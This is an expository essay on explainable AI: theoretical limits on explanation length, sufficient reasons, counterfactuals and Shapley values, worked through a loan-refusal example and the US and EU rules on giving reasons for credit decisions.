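1. Start with a complete explanation of what the AI does with one input. By definition, it contains enough information to calculate the probability of every output.
2. Use those probabilities to give each output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs a code of roughly 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.
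3. Combine the explanation, the code for the right output and a fixed decoding program. The result is a program that produces the right output.
4. That program cannot be shorter than the shortest one that does so. The explanation and the code must therefore be at least about as long, between them, as the output's Kolmogorov complexity.

In symbols,

−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

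where *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the AI gives to the right output *y* for the input *x*, |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, *L* is the largest number of bits needed for a character, and *C*(*y*|*x*) is the complexity. The second logarithm is a small correction, and *c* is a constant that does not depend on the AI or the input.

Suppose the right output has a complexity of 10 million bits, and the AI predicts it well enough to encode it in 1 million bits. The explanation must then supply about 9 million bits, or roughly 1.3 million characters of plain English. It could be shorter only if the AI performed worse or the explanation left something out.

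Suzuki and Wang also argue that two possible ways around the result fail. The first is to explain the model's internal states as well as its outputs, but those states can count as part of the output, so the same inequality applies. The second is to allow long explanations that are easy to understand because they repeat themselves. Any such explanation has a short equivalent, such as "write 01 a million times", and the theorem already excludes short explanations.

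The theorem allows partial explanations. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Under the theorem, an organisation that can accept worse performance could also use a simpler model and explain that model completely.

The theorem also barely limits how short an explanation of a single loan decision can be. A program that prints "refuse" is very short whatever the application contains, so the output's complexity is tiny and the inequality allows a very short explanation. An output's complexity is never much greater than its length, so the proof cannot require a long explanation of one short answer. The theorem matters for long outputs, and for global explanations that have to cover them. Applying it to the bank would mean treating many decisions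 as one long output. Even then, a short explanation would exist if the right decisions followed something like the loan rule, but not if they looked like the table filled in by coin tosses.

The strength of this limit in practice is also uncertain. Suzuki and Wang prove that the required explanation can be arbitrarily long, but their example is an artificial task with one long, patternless right answer. Nobody can calculate the complexity of ordinary language tasks. Suzuki and Wang hypothesise that it is high, since no program wrote good text until there were very large models. This hypothesis seems plausible, but it is unproven.

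The result is a good reason to require explanations to state their limits, but not to accept false ones. If every short explanation of a complex system leaves something out, readers need to know which cases each one covers.

### Does a complete explanation need the true causal model?

Suzuki and Wang's theorem concerns how long a complete explanation must be. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, claims that such an explanation must contain the true causal model of the system. Karimi thinks researchers disagree so much about explanations because they have neglected this standard, not because there is no right answer to compare explanations with.

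A *structural causal model* consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable showing how its causes determine it, and probabilities for any outside influences. A person can use it to calculate what data to expect, what would happen if someone changed a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Karimi sorts questions about AI into three pairs. The first pair is about what explains the distribution of the data and what factors generate it. The second is about how a model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The third is about why the model made a certain decision and why a different input would have changed it. Karimi then argues for two theorems. The first is that someone with the true causal model can answer all six questions completely, given some standard assumptions such as no hidden common causes.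 The second is that someone whose causal model is wrong in any equation, or in the probabilities of the outside influences, will get at least one of the six wrong.

The second theorem is less informative than it sounds. Karimi defines a complete answer as one that agrees exactly with the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model gives at least one wrong answer. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible predictor in statistics, which researchers rarely have but can try to approach. This is a fair defence of the true causal model as an ideal. But the theorem covers all six questions together, so it does not show that answering just one of them requires the true causal model.

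It also matters which causal model is meant. The bank can find out what its loan program would have done with a different input by running the program on that input. It doesn't need to know why people fall into debt. Similarly, a neural network's code and parameters amount to a complete causal model of how it calculates its outputs, but people cannot understand them in that form. Karimi accepts that, for images, even a perfect causal model would not help people if its variables were pixels, until someone translated it into concepts they use.

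Karimi also concedes that explanations based on correlations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies. The argument for causal knowledge is much stronger when someone plans to act on an explanation, because a person who changes one thing often changes others. Suppose a man with low debt, some missed payments and an unsteady income asks why the bank refused him a loan. The bank correctly tells him that a steady income would have been enough. He takes a salaried job in another town, borrows money for a car to get there, and applies again. His income is now steady but his debt is high, so the bank refuses him a second time. The explanation was right about the loan rule, but to give him good advice, the bank would also have needed to know how a new job could affect his debts.

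## What makes a factor a main factor

An explanation's *main factors* are the few factors it lists as having mattered most to an output. Using different exact definitions of "mattered most", the bank could defend telling the refused applicant that these were her income alone, or her debt and missed payments, or her income and debt. The choice of definition has practical consequences, for example for American lenders, who must tell people the principal reasons for a refusal.

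### What was enough for the refusal

A *sufficient reason* is a set of factor values that fixes the output whatever the other factors are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition roughly as

*f*(*x*ₛ, *z*ᵣ) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *z*

where *f* is the model, *x* is the applicant's input, *x*ₛ is the part of it that the reason mentions, and *z*ᵣ fills in all the remaining factors from some other input.

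Her three answers together are a sufficient reason, but that says nothing about which of them mattered. Researchers therefore look for a *minimal* sufficient reason, which stops being sufficient if anyone removes a factor from it. She has two:

- Her income is not steady.
- Her debt is high and she has missed payments.

High debt alone is not enough for a refusal, because an applicant with high debt, a steady income and no missed payments gets the loan. Missed payments alone are not enough either.

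A reason can be minimal without being the smallest. The reason about debt and missed payments has two factors and the one about income has only one, but both are minimal. If the bank reports only one of these reasons, its letter will be true, but the applicant will not learn about the other.

A sufficient reason may justify a decision without explaining how the program reached it. For example, a loan applicant's debt and missed payments can guarantee a refusal even if the program refused her at the income test and never read them.

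### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the output to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and says it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires knowing how the model works internally.

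Either of two smallest changes would get the refused applicant the loan. She could have a steady income and low debt, or a steady income and no missed payments. A steady income alone would not get her the loan, even though her unsteady income was enough for the refusal. To get her approved, a change has to alter at least one factor in every sufficient reason for refusing her. A steady income removes one of those reasons, but her debt and missed payments together would still guarantee a refusal.

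With a larger model, a program has to search for the nearest input that gets a different answer. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give the method that Wachter and colleagues proposed as

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *x*′ is the altered input, *y*′ is the output the person wants, and *d* measures how far *x*′ is from the original input *x*. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises missing the wanted output.

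Which change counts as nearest depends on *d*. If *d* counts the number of changed answers, the refused applicant's two options are equally near, even though she may be able to pay off her debt within a year and cannot undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues did not settle on a general measure of distance. They suggested offering several varied counterfactuals and considering how easily a person can change each factor.

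This freedom can make explanations inconsistent and open to manipulation. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), a study of about 92,000 explanations, found "alarmingly high" disagreement between methods. It also found that someone with bad intentions could pick explanations that included or left out particular factors. Suppose a bank's model approves people with steady incomes if they have low debt or were born in the country. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected foreign-born applicant with a steady income that low debt would have got them the loan, without mentioning place of birth.

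A counterfactual also has to specify the new value. In the loan rule the new value is obvious, because each answer has only one alternative. But if the bank used the actual amount of debt, "you would have got the loan if your debt had not been £20,000" would be useless, because a debt of £30,000 also meets that condition. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove more generally that no method can always give an explanation while also naming only facts that are true of the person now and guaranteeing that every change to exactly those facts would alter the decision.

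### How Shapley values divide the responsibility

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals identify sets of factors, while *attribution methods* give each factor a number. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, relies on *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it.

The calculation needs a *baseline*, which is an input or group of inputs to compare the applicant with. Take an applicant who passes all three tests and so gets the loan. Replace that person's answers with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and note which replacement turns the approval into a refusal. There are six possible orders:

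| Order of replacement | Answer that causes the refusal |
|---|---|
| income, debt, missed payments | income |
| income, missed payments, debt | income |
| debt, income, missed payments | income |
| missed payments, income, debt | income |
| debt, missed payments, income | missed payments |
| missed payments, debt, income | debt |

Income causes the refusal in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3 of the responsibility. Debt and missed payments get 1/6 each.

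Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for the value of factor *j*:

Φ(*j*) = Σ [|*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*!] × (*v*(*J* with *j*) − *v*(*J*))

The sum covers every set *J* of the other factors. *d* is the number of factors, and *v*(*J*) is the output when the factors in *J* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. If the baseline is a group of people, *v*(*J*) is an average. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *J* come before *j*. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the three values are −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6. The minus signs mean that each factor pushed towards refusal.

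Twenty factors have more than two quintillion orders, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The baseline can greatly change the answer. If the bank compares her with the average over all eight combinations of answers, income gets about 56% of the responsibility and the other two factors get about 22% each. If it compares her with someone who got the loan despite missed payments, thanks to a steady income and low debt, income and debt get half each. Missed payments then get nothing, but only because both people have them. All three calculations use the same model and the same applicant.

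### Finding a minimal reason

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient reason is the *deletion algorithm*. It starts with all the factors and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one that the reason can do without. For the refused applicant, trying income first gives:

1. **Drop income?** Yes, because high debt and missed payments still guarantee a refusal.
2. **Drop debt?** No, because missed payments alone do not.
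3. **Drop missed payments?** No, because high debt alone does not.

The result is {debt, missed payments}. Trying debt first gives:

1. **Drop debt?** Yes, because an unsteady income and missed payments still guarantee a refusal.
2. **Drop missed payments?** Yes, because an unsteady income is enough.
3. **Drop income?** No, because the bank approves some applicants.

The result is now {income}. The algorithm worked correctly both times, so a bank that preferred not to mention income could leave it out by choosing the order.

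Such ties may be common. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a set of rules that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as sending a file. The rules use ten factors, which allow 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to find every minimal reason. In 52% of cases, the program found more than one. Reasons for blocking a request had two or three factors, while reasons for allowing one had three to six, because they had to exclude every rule that could have blocked it.

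Arunkumar and colleagues also asked language models to find a minimal reason by querying the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 58% of the time, and its typical mistake was citing one factor too many. After they told it to remove any factor the decision did not depend on, it succeeded 75% of the time. The deletion algorithm always succeeded, with ten checks.

Ten checks take little time if each one is easy, but to confirm that a set of factors is sufficient, a program has to show that no combination of values for the other factors could change the output. It can do this for the loan rule by reading a few rows of a table, but for a neural network it has to prove that the output stays the same across a vast number of inputs. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, say that exact proofs quickly become impractical for realistic networks. They also point out that the order in which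 factors are deleted affects both the length of the reason and the time needed to find it, and that choosing a good order requires knowing which factors matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

Factors that seem unnecessary when tested separately cannot safely be dropped all at once, though doing so would be faster. The refused applicant's reason is still sufficient without any one of her three factors, but not without all three. Boumazouza and colleagues calculate a limit on how much a group of factors could affect the output together, and drop the group if even that much effect would not change the decision. The limits are deliberately pessimistic, so the final reason is still sufficient but may be longer than necessary. This method let them explain a type of image network that had been too large for exact methods.

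Their guarantee covers only inputs within a set distance of the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same kind of restriction. For a loan, the stated factors would guarantee a refusal only as long as the other factors stay close to the applicant's actual values, which is a much weaker claim.

Bassan and colleagues report that a program can quickly find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree's output, but finding the smallest one is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest change that would alter the decision is easy for a tree but NP-hard for a neural network. So a bank may be unable to keep a promise to give the shortest possible reason, even when people can read its model.

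### Reasons that are usually enough

Exact sufficient reasons can become very long, because a single rare exception may require adding another factor. Probabilistic versions allow exceptions. A set of factors is a *δ-sufficient reason* if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the remaining factors vary at random.

If all eight combinations of answers are equally common, the loan rule refuses 75% of people with high debt, so high debt alone is a sufficient reason at δ = 0.75. If instead 90% of applicants have a steady income and 90% have no missed payments, independently of each other and of debt, the rule refuses only 19% of people with high debt. Whether her debt is a sufficient reason therefore depends on who else applies, even though the rule doesn't use that information to decide her case.

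The threshold δ also matters. If all combinations are equally common, the rule refuses 62.5% of applicants, so at δ = 0.6 the bank would not have to name any factor.

Probabilities also make minimal reasons harder to find, because adding a fact can weaken a reason. For example, a bank might refuse someone with a steady income, high debt and missed payments. With none of these facts fixed, the chance of a refusal is 62.5%. Fixing only the steady income lowers it to 25%. At δ = 0.6, a deletion algorithm that tries removing debt, then missed payments, then income will keep both debt and missed payments, although either alone would be enough. A second pass would correct this, but Bassan and colleagues prove that even repeated deletion does not always reach a minimal reason. Finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

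The task is easier for a whole model than for one decision. A global version averages the probability over all inputs, and adding a factor can never lower that average. Deletion therefore works, and Bassan and colleagues show that it is fast for any model if the probabilities come from a fixed set of past cases. For the loan rule, if all combinations are equally common, the average is 0.81 for income alone and 0.56 for debt alone. These figures would help an auditor who wants to know what the model mostly relies on, but the applicant would still not know why the bank refused her.

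### When attribution methods disagree

Until 2022, nobody had closely studied how often explanation methods disagree about the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always tried more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal; bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

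Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model and data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they measured how well each pair of methods agreed on the ranking of seven factors. In 14 of the 15 pairs, the rankings were negatively correlated for at least some defendants, so factors that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods sometimes disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which had 20 factors.

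The methods disagreed more about text than about tables. When they picked the 11 most important words in a news item, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of them in the same position. This measure is strict, because a word ranked third by one method and fourth by another counts as a disagreement, and the methods agreed somewhat more on looser measures. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, but methods that scored individual pixels disagreed strongly, and the rankings from two of them were almost unrelated.

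In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Their reasons included a method's theory, its publication date, and how well the explanation fitted their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and about a third had no clear way to resolve them. Choosing the explanation that feels right is risky because an explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model.

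Later work suggests that many of these conflicts are not errors. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes them mainly to how methods measure an effect, not to differences in quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and aim to calculate the same quantity. The three sets of Shapley values for the refused applicant differ because they do not meet this condition, and none of them contains a mistake. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that methods can differ because they treat related factors differently, and looks for groups of inputs on which they agree.

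This is a good answer to the objection that the methods are broken, but it does not help someone who is given a list of factors without the baseline. Even when methods agree, they can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their three most important factors, and 8% had none in common. In some pairs, only one model's top three included the person's sex. Such differences can be real, because two models may reach the same prediction by relying on different factors. An audit of one model therefore doesn't show what its replacement relies on, even if the two make the same decisions.

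### What an attribution cannot tell you

The size of an attribution is not a reliable guide to whether changing the factor would change the output, although people often read a large value as a sign that it would and zero as a sign that it would not. The refused applicant's income has the largest Shapley value, but changing her income alone would not get her the loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general.

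Their main theorem covers methods that, like SHAP, are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if each factor gets the value it would have had alone whenever the model adds up separate effects.

Suppose a model scores applicants on debt alone, and the baseline is someone with no debt. Completeness requires the value assigned to debt to equal the difference between an applicant's score and the baseline score. If an applicant who owes £10,000 has the same score as the baseline, debt gets a value of zero, whether the score is rising, falling or flat around £10,000.

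The proof extends this idea to models with many factors:

1. Choose two opposite kinds of behaviour near the applicant, such as a score that rises with debt and one that falls.
2. Build one model with each kind of behaviour.
3. Adjust both models far from the applicant, where the baseline lies, until debt has the same value in each.

Someone who sees only that value cannot tell which model the bank is using. In the worst case, they can do no better than guess at random whether more debt would raise or lower the score. The theorem assumes that inputs can vary continuously and that the type of model is flexible enough for step 3, as ordinary neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, for which these methods work well.

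A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict which way an output would move if a factor increased, and whether the output was sensitive to that factor at all. Predictions based on SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only nearby inputs, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

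Their remedy is to test the model directly, by changing a factor many times and checking whether the output changes. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten factors takes about 20,000 queries, even if its output cannot change abruptly. That seems practical for a loan model, which can process an application almost instantly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later showed that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some factors are correlated, and suggested giving a group of factors a single value. Günther and colleagues proved that if a model could be arbitrarily complex, a Shapley value or counterfactual explanation of one decision may tell people nothing about the model's other decisions. The same is true of *anchors*, rules that, when met, usually lead to the same output and so resemble probabilistic sufficient reasons.

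In Wachter and colleagues' example, the person learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, but without some assumption about the model, they cannot conclude that £46,000 would have been enough too. Günther and colleagues show that counterfactual explanations become informative once people know that the model is simple enough, such as a shallow decision tree or a model whose output changes only gradually. A bank could therefore make a counterfactual much more useful by adding that a higher income never counts against anyone, if that is true.

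### Which question each one answers

A sufficient reason is a set of factors that was enough for the decision. It is useful to the loan officer, who can tell from the applicant's debt and missed payments that the refusal would stand even if the bank had misread the applicant's income.

A counterfactual shows what would have had to be different for the result to change, which is what an applicant who plans to try again needs to know. A Shapley value is a factor's share of the difference between the applicant's result and the baseline's. It is the only one of the three that gives each factor a share, but a share means little unless the bank names the baseline.

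Bassan and colleagues cite several studies in which sufficient or contrastive reasons helped people predict a model's behaviour more than attributions did. The loan example fits this finding. The applicant can see from either of her two counterfactuals exactly what would get her a loan, but she could reasonably conclude from the attributions "income 2/3, debt 1/6, missed payments 1/6" that fixing her income would be enough.

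Income is arguably the main factor in her refusal by any of these definitions. It was enough by itself for the refusal, it appears in both of the smallest changes, and it has the largest Shapley value with two of the three baselines and ties for the largest with the third. But a letter that names only her income would leave out half of what she needs to change.

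## When naming the main factors is enough

A list of main factors leaves out most of what a model does, but it may still tell people what they want to know. The argument that such a list can be enough has three steps:

1. An explanation is an answer to somebody's question, so it is good enough if it answers that question.
2. People who receive an unwelcome decision usually ask what counted against them.
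3. The main factors are the things that counted against them most.

If this is right, a bank can explain a refusal in a sentence or two, however complicated its model is.

The second step has some support from the questions that people asked in *Information That Matters* and those that Doshi-Velez and colleagues drew from American law. But people who ask what counted against them usually want to do something with the answer. The refused applicant may want to challenge the decision or to get a loan next time, and a list of factors that is enough for one purpose can be useless for the other.

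### Contesting a decision

A short list of the main factors works best for someone who thinks the decision was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a seasonal worker with low debt and no missed payments because its software misread the income on his bank statements. If the refusal letter names his income as a factor, he knows which documents to send without knowing anything else about the model. A list also lets people object to a factor itself. Someone who learns that a lender counted the age of her car against her can argue that it should not matter.

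For this purpose, the list has to name the factors that weighed most, which may not be the easiest to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare counterfactual explanations with the "principal reasons" that American lenders have to give. Suppose a lender refuses a man a loan mainly because its records show a bankruptcy, although an extra $2,000 of income would have been just enough to outweigh it. A counterfactual explanation that mentions only the $2,000 would be true, but he would not learn from it about the bankruptcy, which might belong to somebody else with the same name.

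Mistakes in unlisted factors are harder to catch. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so a list of four would leave more than 126 for the defendant to take on trust. A mistake serious enough to cause a refusal will often make its factor look like a main one, which would put it on the list. But several small mistakes could together cause a refusal without any of their factors being listed.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct it. The data alone would be a poor substitute for a list of the main factors, since the customer wouldn't know which of a hundred entries to check first. The data and the list together should be enough for most disputes about facts.

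### Getting a different decision next time

A list is less reliable as advice. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that people tend to make when they expect it to help.

One is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. Their example is a lender that considers income and length of employment. To put numbers on it, suppose the lender gives one point for every $1,000 of annual income and ten points for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with 60 points. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has worked in her job for a year gets 55. The lender could truthfully tell her that she needed $5,000 more in annual income or another six months in her job.

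If she follows the advice about income by taking a new job at $52,000, her time in the job resets to zero. She now has 52 points, fewer than before, and the lender refuses her again. If she stays in her current job and gets a raise of $2,500 after three months, she has 47.5 points for income and 12.5 for her time in the job, which is exactly enough. The explanation was correct about each factor alone, but changing jobs affects both. A warning not to change jobs would have been more useful, but a list of things to improve has no place for one.

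Another assumption is that the lender's data can show how changes in different factors compare in size. To find the nearest change that would reverse a decision, a program has to put dollars and years on a common scale, which it usually bases on the spread of values in its training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get a loan from either lender with $7,500 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender would treat the extra income as the larger change and recommend the extra year, while the second would treat it as the smaller change and recommend the extra income. Neither calculation accounts for how hard the applicant would find it to earn more or to wait, which varies from person to person.

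People also have aims other than getting a loan. Someone about to move to an employer with better health insurance would probably be unwise to stay in their current job for the sake of a credit score. A higher income is worth having for many reasons, so it may be the best thing to work on even if another change would satisfy the lender sooner.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, that it rewards steady improvement and that it gives a yes-or-no answer. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year doing what the letter recommended may find that the requirement has changed. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if it has changed its model. A model may also give higher scores to people who have been in a job for two to four years than to those who have been there for five,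 so someone who waits too long can lose the advantage. Lenders also set interest rates, and a borrower who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not learn how to qualify for a cheaper one, or that one exists.

Each of these assumptions sometimes holds. A list of factors is good advice if the model is simple and stable, the factors can change separately, and the lender says how much change is enough. The loan rule meets the first two conditions fairly well, but the refused applicant still needs to know how the factors combine.

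### The power to choose

The organisation that made the decision usually chooses which factors to name. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives lenders a new kind of power over applicants, although the point of an explanation is to give applicants some power back. For example, a lender that uses a counterfactual to tell applicants what to change to get a loan could choose the interest rate those changes would qualify them for. It might pick the rate it thinks best for the borrower, which is paternalistic, or the rate that earns it the most money.

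Even a lender that wanted to give the best advice would have trouble, because it would need to know whether applicants are ill, have a new baby or plan to go back to college. Collecting all that would seriously invade their privacy. People tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, which lenders generally don't have. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering a similar duty for organisations that explain their decisions.

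The lender could instead offer several counterfactuals, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes. Credit Karma, an American company, has such a simulator for credit scores. Either option leaves the choice to applicants, who know their own circumstances, but every answer reveals a little more of the model. Eight queries would be enough to reconstruct the whole loan rule. A company that wants to keep its model secret, or to stop people gaming it, is unlikely to allow unlimited queries.

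Barocas and colleagues want organisations to disclose, at a minimum, the method behind their explanations. This would be easy for a lender to do and would make selective reporting easier to detect. It would not help most applicants directly, since few could work out what a different method would have shown.

### Finding discrimination

A letter can reveal discrimination if the lender scores something like place of birth and honestly reports it. Discrimination is harder to spot when the lender scores a *proxy*, a factor related closely enough to another to stand in for it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies in unfair lending.

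Suppose a bank's model gives points for length of residence, and people born abroad have typically spent less time at their current address. The bank could accurately name "length of residence" in thousands of refusal letters without any recipient discovering that it refuses foreign-born applicants twice as often as others. An auditor would have to compare refusal rates between the groups to find that out.

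Counterfactual explanations can make discrimination even harder to see. Methods that select the easiest changes will leave out characteristics that nobody can change, such as race. Barocas and colleagues warn that people may then believe the outcome depended on things under their control when it largely did not.

In the United States, evidence of unequal refusal rates now also has less legal weight. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Under its former "effects test", a lender could break the law if a practice fell much more heavily on a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test with effect from 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity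 Act Protections in Regulation B* by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change. A proxy now breaks the rule only if the lender designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic, and no list of factors can establish that intention.

One lawsuit in Washington seeks to overturn the change, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second, which two civic organisations filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. According to NCLC, people can still challenge discriminatory effects under some state laws and, for housing loans, under the Fair Housing Act.

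### Repairing a model and predicting what it will do

A list of main factors gives a developer a clue about where to look. If the bank refuses someone with twelve regular monthly payments and gives "income not steady" as the reason, the developer can guess that something went wrong when the software read the statements. The list does not show whether the cause was a bug, an unusual file format or a network trained on too few similar statements. Similarly, if the developers of Rudin's X-ray network learned that it relied on the word "portable", they would know they had a problem, but to fix it they would have to find out how the word had come to predict illness in their data.

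Lists of main factors are least useful for predicting how a model will behave in new conditions. Shapley values, for example, assign no responsibility to a factor whose value is the same in the case being explained as in the baseline. Suppose all the bank's past customers live in one region, and its model takes region as an input. Region will never appear among the main factors, however much a different region would change the model's output. If the bank then opens branches elsewhere, region could decide most cases, and even perfectly accurate past explanations would not have shown this. The bank would have to test the model on applications from the new region before using it there.

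### When no factor stands out

The third step of the argument relies on the assumption that some factors mattered more than the rest. Suppose a lender adds up points for 40 factors, and applicants who barely pass score 5 on each, for a total of 200. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 4 on each, for a total of 160. Any four factors account for only 4 of his 40 missing points, and all 91,390 possible sets of four explain the refusal equally well. A letter naming four factors would be accurate, but it would give him the false impression that those four mattered more than the other 36.

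The lender could combine related factors. If 12 of the 40 concern past payments, "payment history" accounts for 12 of the missing points and looks like a main reason. But a different grouping would produce a different main reason. The most informative explanation is probably that he scored slightly below the usual level on almost everything and that no single improvement would have been enough.

Factors can also matter only in combination. Barocas and colleagues describe a model in which more debt counts against people with low incomes but in favour of people with higher ones, so "debt" might be a main factor for two applicants who need opposite advice. The list then has to include the direction of debt's effect and the income at which it reverses, which makes the list a partial description of the model.

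### Principal reasons in American law

Regulation B required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires lenders to state the principal reason or reasons for the refusal, and to be specific. A lender cannot just cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they did not reach the qualifying score.

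The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It does not require any single method for choosing them. For a credit score, one acceptable method is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark. Another is to compare the applicant with the average for everyone who applied. Any other method is also acceptable if it gives substantially similar results to either of these.

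The two methods can pick different reasons. Suppose a lender scores only income and time in the current job, and requires 55 points.

| | Income | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average for people who only just passed | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Average for all applicants | 28 | 22 | 50 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 10 short on time in the job, so the main reason is income. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 8 and 12, so the main reason is time in the job. For a score that adds up points, these gaps are the applicant's Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the two groups are two baselines. The regulation therefore lets lenders choose the baseline without telling the applicant which one they chose.

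The lender can easily name both factors here, but if there were 30 factors and room to name only four, the choice of method could determine whether a particular factor is listed. Neither method shows what change would have been enough for the applicant to pass. If she raised her income score to 35, the average for people who only just passed, she would have 45 points and still fail.

The official interpretation also does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". That seems harmless for residence, because most people would guess that theirs was too short. It is more of a problem if the model gives higher scores to people who have been in a job for two to four years, because an applicant who reads "length of employment" cannot tell whether hers was too short or too long.

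Regulation B is stricter about faithfulness. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If a single factor leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it. A bank whose program stopped at the income test could not cite the refused applicant's debt and missed payments instead. A bank whose program ran all three tests would also find it hard to defend leaving out her income. A justification would satisfy ISO/IEC in both cases, but American credit law requires something much closer to a rationale.

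Lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons is still in force. NCLC lists the rules on refusal notices among the parts of Regulation B that the 2026 changes did not affect. However, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on the subject on 12 May 2025, including one about credit decisions based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), so lenders have lost some official advice about applying the rules to AI.

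### What the EU's highest court requires

European law starts from the explanation's purpose. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

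She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant, purely automated decision about them. Under the court's earlier SCHUFA ruling, such a decision can include a credit score on which another company relies. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value.

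The EU court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the result. It reasoned that people can't give their view of a decision or effectively contest it until they understand the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court also held that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

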